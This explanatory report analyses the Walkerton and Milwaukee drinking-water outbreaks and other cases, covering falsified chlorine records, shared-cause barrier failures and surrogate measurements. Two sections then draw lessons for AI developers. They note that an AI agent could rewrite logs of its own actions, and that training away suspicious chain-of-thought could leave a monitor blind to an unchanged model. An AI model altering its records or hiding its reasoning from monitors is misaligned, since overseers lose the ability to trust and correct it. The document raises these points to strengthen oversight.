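Well 5 was the weak point. According to the Walkerton Inquiry, it drew all its water from 5 to 8 metres below the surface, in badly fractured limestone covered by about 2.5 metres of soil. After the outbreak, engineers put salt into the ground at a spring beside the well and detected it in the well water within an hour. The bacteria probably took another route in May 2000, through cracks in the bedrock, but the test showed how little the ground protected the well from surface contamination.

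When engineers test-pumped the well in 1978, fecal bacteria appeared within 24 hours. Their findings led to a recommendation that the town consider controlling use of the surrounding land, but no controls followed, and O'Connor later concluded that the town had no legal power to impose them. In 1980, a ministry inspector reported that the untreated water had contained as many as 230 fecal coliforms per 100 millilitres. The ministry then carried out no formal inspection until 1991, by which time its staff had lost sight of the early warnings.

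On 22 April 2000, a veterinarian who kept cattle next to Well 5 spread 70 tons of manure on a field, as close as 81 metres to the well, and worked it into the soil within a day. The inquiry found that he had followed what the province considered best practice and was not at fault. But the practice did not protect Well 5. Bacteria mixed into soil survive longer because they are sheltered from sunlight and drying, and most of the bacteria in this manure were probably still alive three weeks later.

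Then 134 millimetres of rain fell from 8 to 12 May, more than half of it on the last day. A government meteorologist estimated that Walkerton could expect such a wet spell in May about once every 60 years. At that rate, a well in use for 20 years has a better than one in four chance of going through such a spell. The rain was unusual, but it was well within what a water supply should withstand.

The evidence linking the farm to the outbreak is strong. Of 174 confirmed human infections with *E. coli* O157:H7, 94% matched the genetic types in the farm's cattle and manure. After the outbreak, investigators repeatedly found *E. coli* in the untreated water of Well 5 but found none in Wells 6 and 7.

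### Chlorine as a barrier and as an alarm

The ministry required a chlorine residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre at Well 5. That residual would have kept killing microbes, and a drop in it would have warned the operators of contamination.

The chlorine residual cannot exceed the dose. An expert for the Walkerton Inquiry calculated that, with the diluted solution the utility apparently used, the pump at Well 5 could add at most about 0.4 milligrams per litre. At that dose, the well could not have met the required residual even if the water had been perfectly clean. A second engineer used the utility's records of chlorine use and pumping to calculate an average dose of 0.44 milligrams per litre.

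The inquiry did not think the normal, correct chlorine dose would have prevented the outbreak. So much contamination entered the well that it would very likely have used up even a dose large enough to leave a residual of 0.5 on an ordinary day. If the residual had stayed at 0.5, the chlorine would have killed well over 99% of the bacteria and, for practical purposes, prevented the outbreak. Chlorine was therefore a reliable barrier at this well only if somebody treated a falling residual as a warning and raised the dose.

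The low chlorine dose also left little protection in the distribution system, where the iron pipes and the bacterial film inside them used up chlorine. The inquiry concluded that the residual there was normally very low. A higher residual would probably not have been enough. The inquiry regarded it as protection against small local faults, not massive contamination from the source.

Continuous chlorine residual and turbidity monitors at Well 5 could have sounded an alarm and shut off the pump when the residual dropped, before the contaminated water reached the town. Because the well was not staffed around the clock, O'Connor assumed that the ministry would have required an alarm and, in all probability, an automatic shut-off. The town could then have used its other two wells.

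The turbidity monitor was meant to detect a problem that a chlorine monitor could miss. Particles in cloudy water can shelter bacteria from chlorine, so live bacteria may pass through even when the chlorine residual looks adequate. According to Ontario's guidelines, this had happened in water with a residual as high as 0.5. The inquiry doubted that it happened in Walkerton, where nobody reported cloudy water, but a chlorine monitor alone could not have ruled it out. A continuous turbidity monitor cost about $8,000.

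A daily manual check could not have done the same job. Water stayed in Walkerton's pipes for less than a day, on average, before somebody used it. An operator who measured the residual once a day would very likely have discovered the contamination within 24 hours, or possibly 48, but many people would have drunk the water by then.

O'Connor's conclusion that monitors would have prevented the outbreak depends partly on how the operators would have behaved. He rejected the suggestion that they would have switched the pump back on after an automatic shut-off, but this is harder to prove than the chemistry, given that they had disregarded other requirements. An automatic shut-off at least stops the pump without relying on an operator, who would then have to restart it deliberately.

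### Twenty years of invented readings

Without continuous monitors, detecting a problem depended on someone measuring the chlorine by hand. Frank Koebel visited Well 5 on 13 and 14 May, when contaminated water was very likely entering the system. He did not measure the chlorine on either day, and he wrote false readings on the daily operating sheet.

That sheet lists a residual of 0.75 for each of the nine days Well 5 ran in the first half of May. Nine identical readings were not believable, because the utility's instrument could detect differences of 0.01. They were also impossible, because a dose of about 0.4 cannot leave a residual of 0.75. Anyone who compared the recorded residuals with the utility's chlorine use could have seen the problem, although the operators sometimes invented the chlorine-use figures too.

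The utility had recorded false chlorine residuals for as long as it had operated Well 5. In 1979 an inspector measured a residual of 0.3 mg/L there, where the utility had recorded 0.5. Operators told the Walkerton Inquiry that they measured the residual only about once a week and often guessed it from a gauge on the chlorinator. The inquiry's only objective evidence of how much chlorine they normally added was nine readings that ministry inspectors took at the wells in 1991, 1995 and 1998. All nine were below 0.5 mg/L, and they averaged 0.27. In his annual report for 1998, Stan Koebel, the utility's general manager, gave the ministry an average of 0.60, which he had calculated from the invented numbers.

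The operators also mislabelled the samples they sent for bacterial testing. They filled bottles at whichever tap was convenient and labelled them with the addresses where they were supposed to sample. Allan Buckle, a labourer without an operator's licence, said that 99.9% of his samples labelled with one address in town came from the tap at Well 7. Stan Koebel blamed "complacency", and Frank said that he "didn't need the aggravation". The laboratory's results could therefore be correct for every bottle but misleading about the water in the pipes.

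One set of bottles from 15 May exposed the practice. The bottle marked as untreated water from Well 7 was clean, while the one marked as treated water from the same well was heavily contaminated with *E. coli*, even though treatment does not add *E. coli* to water. The inquiry concluded that Buckle had most likely filled the bottles at the utility's workshop, just downstream of Well 5.

Neither brother meant to hurt anyone. They believed Walkerton's water was safe without chlorine, and they often drank it untreated at the wells. Some residents complained about the taste of chlorine and pressed Stan Koebel to use less. The ministry had licensed both men for their experience, without an examination. Stan Koebel counted a marketing course towards his required training and did not know what *E. coli* was.

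The inquiry directly linked the low chlorine doses to the missing measurements. The operators had little reason to measure a residual they weren't trying to achieve, and once they stopped measuring it, they invented readings to hide both failures.

### Six days from the laboratory to the health unit

A&L Canada Laboratories, the utility's testing laboratory, told Stan Koebel by telephone on 17 May that samples from 15 May contained *E. coli*. It told nobody else, and the health unit did not learn of the results until 23 May.

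The laboratory, A&L, had begun testing Walkerton's water only a few weeks earlier. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation* explains that a provincial guideline called for laboratories to report unsafe results to the ministry, which would then tell the local medical officer of health. A&L did not know about the guideline. Some other private laboratories knew about it but chose not to follow it, because they thought only a law could override their duty of confidentiality to clients. Medical laboratories already had a legal duty to report certain diseases within 24 hours, but Ontario did not put a similar duty on water laboratories until August 2000.

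Koebel testified that he had thought it was the laboratory's job to tell the ministry. That doesn't explain why, when the health unit called on 19 May to ask about the water because children were ill, he answered that he thought it was "okay". O'Connor concluded that he concealed the test results to hide the fact that he had knowingly let Well 7 pump unchlorinated water into the town from 15 May until shortly before that call, when his staff finished installing a new chlorinator. The test results mattered a great deal, but the violation he was hiding had probably made little difference, because Well 7 was not the source of the outbreak.

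From 19 May Koebel flushed the pipes and added large amounts of chlorine, apparently hoping that new samples would be clean by the time anyone found out about the old ones. On 20 May he gave the health unit his latest chlorine readings, which somewhat reassured its staff. The readings looked good because he had just added more chlorine, and they gave no information about the water people had already drunk. A reading at Well 5 a week earlier would almost certainly have raised the alarm.

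An employee, Robert McKay, called the ministry's emergency line anonymously that same day and reported that water samples had failed. A ministry staff member then checked the report by telephoning Koebel, who had the most reason to deny it and who gave the impression that the only bad results came from a construction site.

The health unit had other reasons to doubt that the water was responsible. People usually catch *E. coli* O157:H7 from food, some of the patients lived outside Walkerton, and the staff knew of no earlier outbreak of it from a treated water supply in North America. The health unit issued a boil water advisory at 1:30 p.m. on 21 May, after a hospital laboratory confirmed the infection in a patient. Local radio stations broadcast the advisory, but some residents did not hear about it that day. The health unit also took its own water samples at 20 places, and two samples,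 both from dead ends in the network, tested positive. When staff confronted Koebel on 23 May, he told them about the results he had received on the 17th.

By then Frank Koebel, on his brother's instructions, had rewritten the May operating sheet for Well 7 to show the well idle from 3 to 9 May. No other well was running on most of those days, and the town could store at most two days' water. A separate electronic log of the pumps showed that Well 7 had been supplying the town all along, and the inquiry relied on that log instead of the sheet.

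### What earlier action would have changed

O'Connor estimated how much harm different actions would have prevented. The later the action, the less it would have achieved.

| Action | When it would have taken effect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at Well 5 | Before contaminated water entered the pipes | No outbreak |
| Daily chlorine measurements by hand | Within 24 or possibly 48 hours of contamination | A much smaller outbreak, probably with fewer deaths |
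| Boil water advisory on 18 May | Three days before the real one | 400 to 500 fewer illnesses, and possibly one fewer death |
| Boil water advisory on 19 May | Two days before the real one | 300 to 400 fewer illnesses, but probably no fewer deaths |

The health unit would have issued its advisory by 19 May if Koebel had told the truth that day, or if the laboratory had reported the results to the authorities on 17 May. That would have spared 13% to 17% of the people who became ill. Koebel's concealment did not cause most of the harm, because people were mainly exposed between 13 and 16 May, before the laboratory had any results for him to conceal.

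Bacterial tests were too slow to prevent this outbreak because the utility took samples once a week, the laboratory received them the next day, and a test took at least another 24 hours. A chlorine measurement takes minutes, so the failure to measure chlorine did much more harm than the later lies.

### Failures with shared causes

At the inquiry, the Ontario government argued that Stan Koebel was the sole cause of the disaster. O'Connor completely rejected this in the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Ministry of the Environment*. Part of the ministry's job was to catch operators' failures, so those failures could not excuse the ministry. Only continuous monitors could have fully prevented the outbreak, and the ministry should have required them. O'Connor thought it unreasonable to expect the operators of a small system to realize on their own that they needed these monitors.

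The ministry approved Well 5 in 1979 without attaching any operating conditions. By 1992 it had standard conditions for new wells but did not apply them to old ones. In 1994 it changed its guidelines to call for continuous monitors at wells like Well 5, but again did not check which existing wells the change affected. The utility put $6,000 in its 1997 budget for a chlorine monitor, but intended it for Well 7, the safest of the three wells, and never bought it.

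The ministry's inspectors also missed the problem. The ministry gave about a week's notice of each visit, and before the 1991 inspection Koebel set the chlorine to what he thought was a high enough level. The inspector still measured only 0.3 and 0.35. In 1998 the inspector looked only at the current month's operating sheet, because her instructions didn't require her to look further back. That sheet happened to contain a believable range of readings, and Koebel had altered entries on it a few days earlier. On the sheets for previous months, she would have seen the same two numbers repeated.

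The 1998 inspection report listed low chlorine, too few samples and repeated findings of *E. coli*. Koebel promised improvements, and in January 1999 a ministry official thanked him for "a noticeable improvement" in the waterworks' operation. When the outbreak began, more than two years after the inspection, the ministry had not scheduled another. The utility's commissioners had also received the report, and accepted Koebel's word that he would fix the problems. The local public health inspector read the report and filed it, assuming that the ministry would deal with them.

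Budget cuts weakened these checks further. By 1998–99 the province had cut the ministry's annual budget by more than $200 million and its staff by over 750 people, or more than 30%. In 1996 it also closed its laboratories to routine municipal water tests, so most towns turned to unregulated private laboratories. The cabinet approved the cuts despite warnings of increased risks to health. The ministry had already overlooked the danger at Well 5 and the invented readings for years before 1996, but O'Connor concluded that the cuts made it less likely to discover either problem.

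The barriers in Walkerton failed together, but not all for the same reason. The operators believed the water was safe, so they used low doses of chlorine, which weakened disinfection at the well and left little chlorine in the pipes. The same belief led them to stop measuring chlorine and to invent records, which left them without a warning and misled the inspectors. Later, Koebel delayed the response because he wanted to hide another bad practice. The same few people controlled treatment, monitoring and reporting, so one mistaken belief could damage all three.

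O'Connor found that the ministry's failure to require the missing monitors was unrelated to what the operators were doing wrong. Honest operators with the same equipment could have made the outbreak much smaller but probably could not have prevented it. Monitors with an automatic shut-off could have prevented it even with these operators in charge, if O'Connor was right about how they would have responded.

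Hospital tests, the health unit's samples and the electronic pump log, all outside the Koebels' control, provided the evidence that eventually exposed the problem. But independent measurement was not enough by itself. Ministry inspectors had measured low chlorine in Walkerton on all three of their visits in the 1990s, and nobody made the utility correct it.

### What an inquiry can establish

O'Connor heard 114 witnesses over nine months, and lawyers could cross-examine them. The operators admitted under oath to practices they had hidden for two decades, which a survey of water utilities would probably have missed. O'Connor could also compare their testimony with genetic tests, pump logs and the ministry's files. This makes the inquiry strong evidence of how one failure led to another.

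O'Connor's estimates of what would have happened otherwise are less certain. The Walkerton Inquiry stated many conclusions as probabilities, with "very likely" meaning more than "likely", and left out some remote possibilities for readability. It also defined cause broadly. O'Connor had no power to decide legal liability, and he counted failures to prevent the outbreak, or merely to reduce its risk, as causes. That suited his purpose of making water safer, but it produces a long list of causes after any disaster, because almost every organisation involved could have done more.

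An inquiry into one outbreak cannot show how often such failures occur. Governments appoint inquiries after people die, but rarely when an operator invents readings during a dry spring and no one falls ill, or when a monitor shuts off a pump in time. Walkerton's operators falsified records for more than 20 years before conditions combined to cause the outbreak, and operators in other towns may have done the same without being caught. The case proves that barriers can share a hidden cause of failure, but to estimate how common this is, researchers need to compare many water supplies, including those where nothing went wrong.

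### Questions for AI developers

An AI developer could repeat Walkerton's failures of measurement and disclosure, which had little to do with water as such. It matters who measures whether an AI safeguard works. A company that builds a classifier, tests it and publishes its miss rate holds much the same combination of roles as the Koebels did. Its figures may be accurate, and its staff probably understand their system far better than the Koebels understood theirs, but an outsider who has only those figures cannot check them. In Walkerton, nine measurements by inspectors were better evidence than 20 years of daily entries. A few outside tests of an AI system might be similarly useful, especially if the developer does not know when they will happen and cannot adjust the system beforehand.

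It also matters who can alter the record. Frank Koebel could rewrite a sheet of paper, but his version did not match the electronic log. AI developers log what their classifiers block and what their models do, and the people whose work those logs reflect may be able to edit or delete them. Unlike a chlorine pump, an AI agent could also alter the record of its own actions if it can write to the log files.

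The laboratory in Walkerton did its test correctly and reported the bad result to its client, the one person with a strong reason to keep it quiet. A contractor who tests an AI model may be in the same position, bound by a confidentiality agreement and with no clear duty to tell a regulator or the public. Employees may have a number to call, as McKay did, but the call helps only if the person who answers can check the facts without asking the manager.

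## Case report: Milwaukee, 1993

Walkerton's only treatment was chlorine, which its operators neglected. Milwaukee, a city on Lake Michigan, had two large plants that settled, filtered and chlorinated their water and met every legal standard. In March and April 1993 the southern plant nevertheless sent out water containing *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes watery diarrhoea and can kill people with weak immune systems. *Surveillance for Waterborne-Disease Outbreaks*, a federal review of 1993 and 1994 by Kramer, Herwaldt and colleagues, calls the resulting outbreak the largest documented outbreak of waterborne disease in the United States since record keeping began in 1920.

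### One chemical step behind two barriers

*Lessons from the Massive Waterborne Outbreak of Cryptosporidium Infections, Milwaukee, 1993*, by three of the investigators, Davis, Mac Kenzie and Addiss, describes the treatment. Water flowed into the southern plant from an intake 1.4 miles offshore. The plant added chlorine and a coagulant, stirred the water, let the clumped particles settle, and passed the water through eight beds of sand.

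*Cryptosporidium* travels between hosts as an oocyst, a tough capsule 3 to 6 thousandths of a millimetre across (Marsh, 2023, *Public Water Supply Contamination*). It is so small that it hardly sinks by itself, and the gaps between sand grains are much wider than it is. Particles in lake water carry electric charges that keep them apart. The coagulant counteracts these charges, so the particles can stick together in clumps heavy enough to settle. Particles that don't settle can stick to the sand.

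A wrong dose of coagulant therefore weakens both settling and filtration. Fewer particles settle, so more reach the filters, and the sand traps a smaller share of them. Suppose that with good coagulation, settling removes 90% of the oocysts and filtration removes 99% of the rest, for a total of 3 logs. If a bad dose lowers both figures to 50%, a quarter of the oocysts get through, and the two barriers together provide only 0.6 logs. The National Research Council had Milwaukee in mind when it warned against counting settling and filtration as independent barriers, and it concluded that this kind of failure contributed to the outbreak.

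### Was the new coagulant to blame?

In September 1992 both Milwaukee plants replaced alum, their traditional coagulant, with polyaluminium chloride. Alum tends to make water more acidic, and the utility was concerned that this would leach lead and copper from old pipes. The southern plant went back to alum on 2 April 1993, in the middle of the outbreak, which is an obvious reason to suspect the new chemical.

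The turbidity records do not support the switch from alum to polyaluminium chloride as the whole explanation. Instruments measure turbidity by how much light a sample scatters, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). The northern plant had made the same switch, and its treated water never exceeded 0.45 NTU from February to April. The southern plant's water was already much clearer by 1 April, while the plant was still using polyaluminium chloride. Three days after the plant returned to alum, turbidity rose again, to 1.5 NTU. WaterWorld's *How conditions and coagulant type can effect Cryptosporidium removal by filtration* notes that some researchers have linked Cryptosporidium removal to particular coagulants, while others put more weight on getting the chemical treatment right in general.

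Incorrect dosing is a more likely fault than the coagulant itself. According to Davis and colleagues, staff at the southern plant had no experience of adjusting the new coagulant when turbidity in the treated water jumped. *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water* (Haycock, 2025) quotes the original investigation's finding that the plant's streaming-current monitor, which could have helped staff set the right dose, was not in use because it had been installed incorrectly. The investigators found no mechanical breakdown in the filters or the mixing equipment.

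A deep snowpack melted quickly, and rainfall between 21 March and 20 April broke the 1929 record by 30%. Sewers overflowed, and some sewage reached the harbour disinfected but not fully treated. Unusual north-easterly winds probably pushed it towards the southern intake. Marsh thinks the rapid changes in the lake water also made it hard to find the right dose. If so, the storms weakened source protection and treatment at the same time. However, Davis and colleagues found no correlation between turbidity in the untreated water and in the treated water.

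Two loops may then have concentrated the parasite. Operators clean a sand filter by running water backwards through it, and both Milwaukee plants returned this dirty wash water to the start of treatment to save on chemicals. In a hypothetical case where settling removes half the oocysts and the filters catch nearly all the rest, returning everything the filters catch eventually doubles the load entering treatment. If poor coagulation cuts removal by settling to 20%, and the filters catch 90% of what remains, the load rises to about 3.6 times what the lake supplies.

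In the other loop, infected people in the city excreted billions of oocysts into the sewers, and these could reach the lake and then the intake. Genetic tests of samples from four patients are consistent with this, since the parasite matched a type found in humans and did not infect calves or mice. But four samples are too few to show where the parasite in such a large outbreak first came from, and the investigators never established its origin.

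### What chlorine did and did not kill

Chlorine was the remaining treatment barrier. According to Kramer and colleagues, inactivating 99% of *Cryptosporidium* oocysts takes an exposure of 7,200 mg·min/L (concentration multiplied by time), or five days at 1 milligram per litre. The residual that Ontario required at Walkerton, 0.5 milligrams per litre after 15 minutes, corresponds to an exposure of 7.5. If log removal rises in proportion to exposure, 7.5 would inactivate about 0.5% of the oocysts. The percentage would have been even lower in Milwaukee in March, because the 7,200 figure applies to water at 25°C and chlorine works more slowly in the cold.

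Chlorine backs up filtration against *E. coli*, but against *Cryptosporidium* Milwaukee relied on settling and filtration, which both depended on coagulation. An engineer who applied the Council's strongest-barrier-out test to this parasite by removing coagulation would have found almost no protection left.

Chlorine also made one of the warnings useless. It kills the coliform bacteria that operators test for but not *Cryptosporidium*, so the negative samples from both plants from February through April showed only that the chlorine was working. Among drinking water outbreaks with coliform tests, Kramer and colleagues reported coliforms in 11 of the 12 with a bacterial or unknown cause, but in only 5 of the 9 caused by parasites such as *Cryptosporidium*. In the parasite outbreaks, tests found coliforms in all three supplies with untreated water and in two of the six with chlorinated water.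 These numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if chlorine kills coliforms and spares the parasites.

### Two weeks of cloudy water

Turbidity was the one routine measurement that changed.

| Date in 1993 | Southern plant | City |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Treated water reaches 0.35 NTU, after staying at or below 0.25 since February | |
| 23 March to 1 April | Daily maximum is at least 0.45 NTU, with peaks of 1.7 on 28 and 30 March | Visitors who arrive from 24 March onwards later become ill |
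| 5 April | Turbidity reaches 1.5 NTU | Health department learns of widespread absences from work and school |
| 7 April | | Laboratories report *Cryptosporidium* in eight patients; the mayor tells residents to boil their water |
| 9 April | The plant closes | |

The plant's closing date comes from *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (Mac Kenzie, Hoxie and colleagues, 1994), the original report of the investigation, but Davis and colleagues give 7 April in one passage. No one lost water when the plant closed, because the northern plant could supply the whole city.

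In the ten years to January 1993, treated water at the southern plant had never exceeded 0.4 NTU, so 1.7 NTU was extraordinary, but it was legal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum contaminant levels for turbidity* (1975) allowed an average of 1 unit over a month and 5 units over two consecutive days. According to the text of the rule on FindLaw, these limits applied to filtered supplies until 29 June 1993. Kramer and colleagues describe the limit differently, as 1.0 NTU in 95% of daily measurements each month, but agree that the plant complied. A monthly average can stay low despite a short spike. If the plant had produced water at 1.7 NTU for the last nine days of March and at 0.35 NTU for the rest of the month, its average would have been 0.74 NTU.

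Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a stricter limit was due to start on 29 June, requiring 95% of measurements to be no higher than 0.5 NTU. Kramer and colleagues write that Milwaukee's utility would not have met this standard. William Mac Kenzie, a federal epidemiologist who worked on the case, said in Infectious Disease News' *Cryptosporidium in Milwaukee's water supply caused widespread illness* (2012) that even the new standards would not have stopped the outbreak. Both statements can be true, because people may drink the water for days before a plant breaks a monthly limit, and breaking it does not shut the plant.

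The absences that alerted the health department came about two weeks after the first big rise in turbidity. Infected people took a median of seven days to become ill, so even a perfect system for reporting illness would have detected the contamination about a week late. Medical testing added to the delay. One hospital tested more than 200 patients for bacteria over a weekend, ran out of culture medium and found none of the usual pathogens. Laboratories did not routinely test for *Cryptosporidium*. They ran 42 tests for it between 1 March and 6 April, nearly all on patients with HIV, and then more than 1,000 in a single week. Nearly a third of the tests were positive in each period, but the dozen or so early positives did not lead anyone to suspect an outbreak.

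### Clear water can carry the parasite

Turbidity is useful as a surrogate indicator because a filter that lets many particles through may also let oocysts through. But clay, silt and plankton make water cloudy without making anyone ill, and Milwaukee's plants had produced cloudy water before with no known outbreak. Mac Kenzie recalled that waterworks officials treated turbidity as a matter of appearance. They underestimated its importance, but their experience gave them little reason to connect it with disease.

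Turbidity can also fail in the more dangerous direction, by staying low while pathogens pass through the plant. In Milwaukee, investigators found that more illnesses than expected had begun before 23 March, which suggests that some oocysts got through before turbidity rose much. The contamination was probably lighter then. One study looked for people who had become ill after visiting the area for less than 48 hours from 15 March onwards, and the 94 it found had all visited between 24 March and 5 April. Turbidity therefore matched the worst period fairly well but may have missed the start.

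Other outbreaks show more clearly that low turbidity does not guarantee safe water. Haycock quotes the investigators of an outbreak in England, who reported that turbidity stayed below 0.5 NTU. In Las Vegas, an outbreak began in December 1993 and lasted about seven months. Kramer and colleagues report that turbidity in the city's treated water had averaged less than 0.1 NTU over the three preceding years, with no marked increase before or during the outbreak. Even if Milwaukee's plant had met a limit several times stricter than the one in force, an outbreak would still have been possible.

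Testing for the parasite itself was slow, difficult and unstandardised in 1993. The best samples from the outbreak were blocks of ice that a manufacturer had made for sculptures and kept because they contained visible impurities. Melted ice from 25 March contained 13.2 oocysts per 100 litres, and ice from 9 April contained 6.7. Even at the higher concentration, someone who drank half a litre would have had less than a one in ten chance of swallowing an oocyst, yet about a third of the ill visitors had drunk less than a quarter of a litre of tap water. Concentrations in the tap water must therefore have been much higher at times. Freezing breaks oocysts open, which may have lowered the counts, and the March ice was made before turbidity peaked.

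A surrogate measurement has to suit the hazard. Measuring the chlorine residual would have revealed the problem at Walkerton, but it would not have shown whether Milwaukee's water was free of Cryptosporidium, which resists chlorine.

### How many people became ill

The figure of 403,000 comes from a telephone survey. Mac Kenzie and colleagues dialled random numbers in Milwaukee and the four surrounding counties, and 73% of the 840 households they selected took part. Of 1,663 household members, 436, or 26%, reportedly had watery diarrhoea between 1 March and 28 April. The investigators subtracted a background rate of 0.5% a month and applied the rest to a population of about 1.6 million. The often quoted figure of 4,400 people in hospital comes from the same survey, in which about five people, 1.1% of those with watery diarrhoea, had been admitted.

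The main published challenge to this method is Hunter and Syed's *A community survey of self-reported gastroenteritis undertaken during an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis* (2002). During a heavily publicised outbreak in north-west England in 1999, they sent questionnaires to 120 homes in each of four affected towns and four nearby towns with a different water supply. In the affected towns, 13% of people reported diarrhoea, compared with 14% in the others. Applying the Milwaukee method would have given about 151,800 cases, although the survey found no sign that the outbreak had caused any extra diarrhoea. Hunter and Syed blamed recall bias, because people who have read about an outbreak are more likely to remember an upset stomach and to date it to the weeks of the outbreak.

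They also considered 0.5% a month far too low as a background rate, and cited surveys that found 6.7% in Britain and 11.7% in the United States. Over the two months of the Milwaukee survey, the British rate would reduce the estimate to roughly 200,000 and the American rate to less than 50,000. These corrections probably go too far, because the two rates are for diarrhoea in general and the Milwaukee survey asked only about watery diarrhoea. But they show how much the estimate depends on the assumed background rate.

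Some of the other evidence does not rely on memory, because nursing homes had been recording their residents' diarrhoea as it happened. Cases rose sharply in early April in homes supplied by the southern plant, but stayed at the usual level in homes supplied by the northern one. A home in the south with its own well had no increase. About half of the stool samples from residents with diarrhoea in the south contained *Cryptosporidium*, while none of the 12 from the north did. This is strong evidence that the southern plant's water caused the outbreak.

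It also raises a question about the telephone survey, in which 26% of people in the northern plant's area reported watery diarrhoea, half the rate in the southern plant's area. Many northerners may have drunk the southern plant's water at work, which nursing home residents would not have done. Recall bias would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the survey data.

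Stored blood samples from children tested for lead show that in southern Milwaukee the share with antibodies to *Cryptosporidium* rose from 7% before the outbreak to about 80% afterwards. Davis and colleagues conclude that the outbreak affected considerably more people than originally estimated. But many of these children had no symptoms, so the result does not confirm 403,000 illnesses. Laboratories confirmed only 739 cases, but the true total is certainly far higher, because few people with diarrhoea give a sample. The outbreak probably made at least tens of thousands of people ill, and perhaps several hundred thousand.

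### How many died

Estimates of deaths vary less. The best study is a review of death certificates, *Cryptosporidiosis-associated mortality following a massive waterborne outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Hoxie, Davis and colleagues, 1997). In about two years before the outbreak, four certificates in the Milwaukee area listed cryptosporidiosis as a cause of death. In the two years afterwards, 54 did, and AIDS was the underlying cause in 85% of those deaths. In the first six months after the outbreak, there were also 19 more AIDS deaths than earlier trends predicted, on certificates that did not mention the parasite. Subtracting the 4 from the 54 and adding the 19 gives 69, the total that Davis and colleagues use.

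The 95% confidence interval for the 19 extra deaths runs from 12 to 26, which alone would put the total between 62 and 76. Doctors may also have been quicker to list the parasite on death certificates after so much publicity. Some press figures are higher. WUWM's *'It's Something I'll Never Forget'* (2019) gives 104 deaths, and Infectious Disease News mentions an estimated 100 early deaths among people with HIV. Mac Kenzie explained that it is hard to distinguish people who died of the infection from people who died with it. Deaths among people with HIV fell below the expected number after the first six months, so some of those who died had probably lost months of life rather than years.

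### Accurate records and a faulty process

People made mistakes in Milwaukee too. At the southern plant, the dosing monitor was badly installed, the continuous turbidity monitors were not running, and staff measured turbidity only every eight hours. Mac Kenzie thought officials were slow to share what they knew. But the turbidity records were sound enough for the investigators to reconstruct events from them, whereas the Koebels at Walkerton had invented theirs. No rule required anyone in Milwaukee to act on the two weeks of readings they had.

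An outside inspector might not have helped either. When an EPA engineer examined the plants, both met state and federal standards. The barriers failed because two of them depended on the same chemical step and the third could not kill the parasite.

Milwaukee's repairs dealt with both problems. The city spent $89 million between 1993 and 1998, partly on moving the southern intake 4,200 feet further out, away from the harbour's contamination. It also added ozone, which can damage the oocyst's wall. Neither measure relies on coagulation, unlike settling and filtration. The utility stopped recycling wash water and fitted every filter with a continuous turbidity monitor that shuts the filter down above 0.3 NTU. With that setting in 1993, filters would probably have started shutting down on 18 March, five days before the long rise in turbidity began.

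### Shared steps and stand-in measures in AI

An AI developer could list what each of its safeguards depends on. Several may depend on the same thing, such as a written policy defining harmful requests, a set of labelled examples, or one model from which the developer built both the chatbot and its classifiers. If the policy omits a type of dangerous request, safety training and classifiers may both miss it, yet still score well on tests the developer wrote from that policy. Developers also change shared components for unrelated reasons, as Milwaukee changed its coagulant to protect people from lead. After such a change, they need to test every safeguard that depends on the component, including those they haven't altered.

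They also need to know whether their measurements track the hazard. The share of harmful prompts that a model refuses in a standard test is quick to measure and sensitive to many faults, but it is a surrogate for something harder to find out, such as whether a persistent user can obtain dangerous help. A high refusal rate could be as poor a guide to that as the water's clarity was to its safety in Las Vegas.

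Milwaukee's coliform tests suggest a more specific check, on whether one safeguard suppresses the signal that another relies on. A developer might train a model until it stops writing suspicious reasoning in its chain of thought, and then rely on a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The monitor would raise fewer alarms whether the model's behaviour had improved or only its wording had changed. To find out which, the developer would need evidence from something the training did not target, such as how the model uses its software tools.

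## Outbreak surveys and studies of reform

Walkerton and Milwaukee became famous because of how many people fell ill there, so they may not be typical outbreaks. In 2002 Steve Hrudey of the University of Alberta and his colleagues compared 19 outbreaks in six countries. The Walkerton Inquiry summarised their findings by barrier.

| Barrier | Problem | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Source protection | Heavy rain or snow polluted the source | 9 |
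| | Poorly placed intake | 2 |
| | Local geography | 3 |
| Treatment | Filtration failed | 3 |
| | Disinfection was missing or inadequate | 5 |
| Distribution system | Any failure | 6 |
| Monitoring | Any failure | 2 |
| Response | Poor response to warning signs | 5 |

The counts add up to 35 problems, or about 1.8 per outbreak. The inquiry concluded that outbreaks typically involve two or more barriers failing at once. The average is consistent with that conclusion, but it would be the same if four outbreaks had five problems each and the other 15 had only one.

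Walkerton, where heavy rain washed manure into a well, resembles the largest group of outbreaks. Filtration failures like Milwaukee's were less common. The low count of monitoring failures is probably misleading. In all 19 outbreaks, people became ill before anyone stopped the water, so Hrudey and his colleagues presumably counted only cases in which existing monitoring failed. O'Connor, by contrast, treated the absence of a monitor at Walkerton as decisive.

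### Bramham, North Battleford and Havelock North

In 1980, staff at Bramham in England could not check the chlorine beyond the dosing pump. Customers had complained about the taste, so the supplier kept the chlorine below 0.01 milligrams per litre, a fiftieth of the residual that Ontario required at Walkerton. When a blocked sewer leaked through fractured limestone into one of the four wells, the residual had so little room to fall that the drop would have been a weak warning even with the right equipment. Britain had already had several similar outbreaks, according to the Walkerton Inquiry, but suppliers had published little about them.

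North Battleford, a Canadian city of 15,000, had an outbreak of *Cryptosporidium* in the spring of 2001, less than a year after Walkerton. *Cryptosporidium Outbreak (Water Treatment Failure)* (Jameson, Hung and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs it from the report of a public inquiry. The city took some of its water from a river, 3.5 kilometres downstream of its own sewage outfall. On 20 March workers drained the settling tank, repaired its floor and cleaned out all the sludge, some of which they normally left to help settling start again. They then discarded the tank's water for about three and a half hours, down from at least ten hours in earlier years.

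Settling did not recover, and water sometimes left the tank cloudier than the river. Particles soon broke through the filters. When operators washed the filters, they let dirty water into the tanks of finished water. As in Milwaukee, settling and filtration deteriorated together, and chlorine could not make up for it. Operators could measure only the combined turbidity from two banks of filters, so they could not see whether one bank was doing worse.

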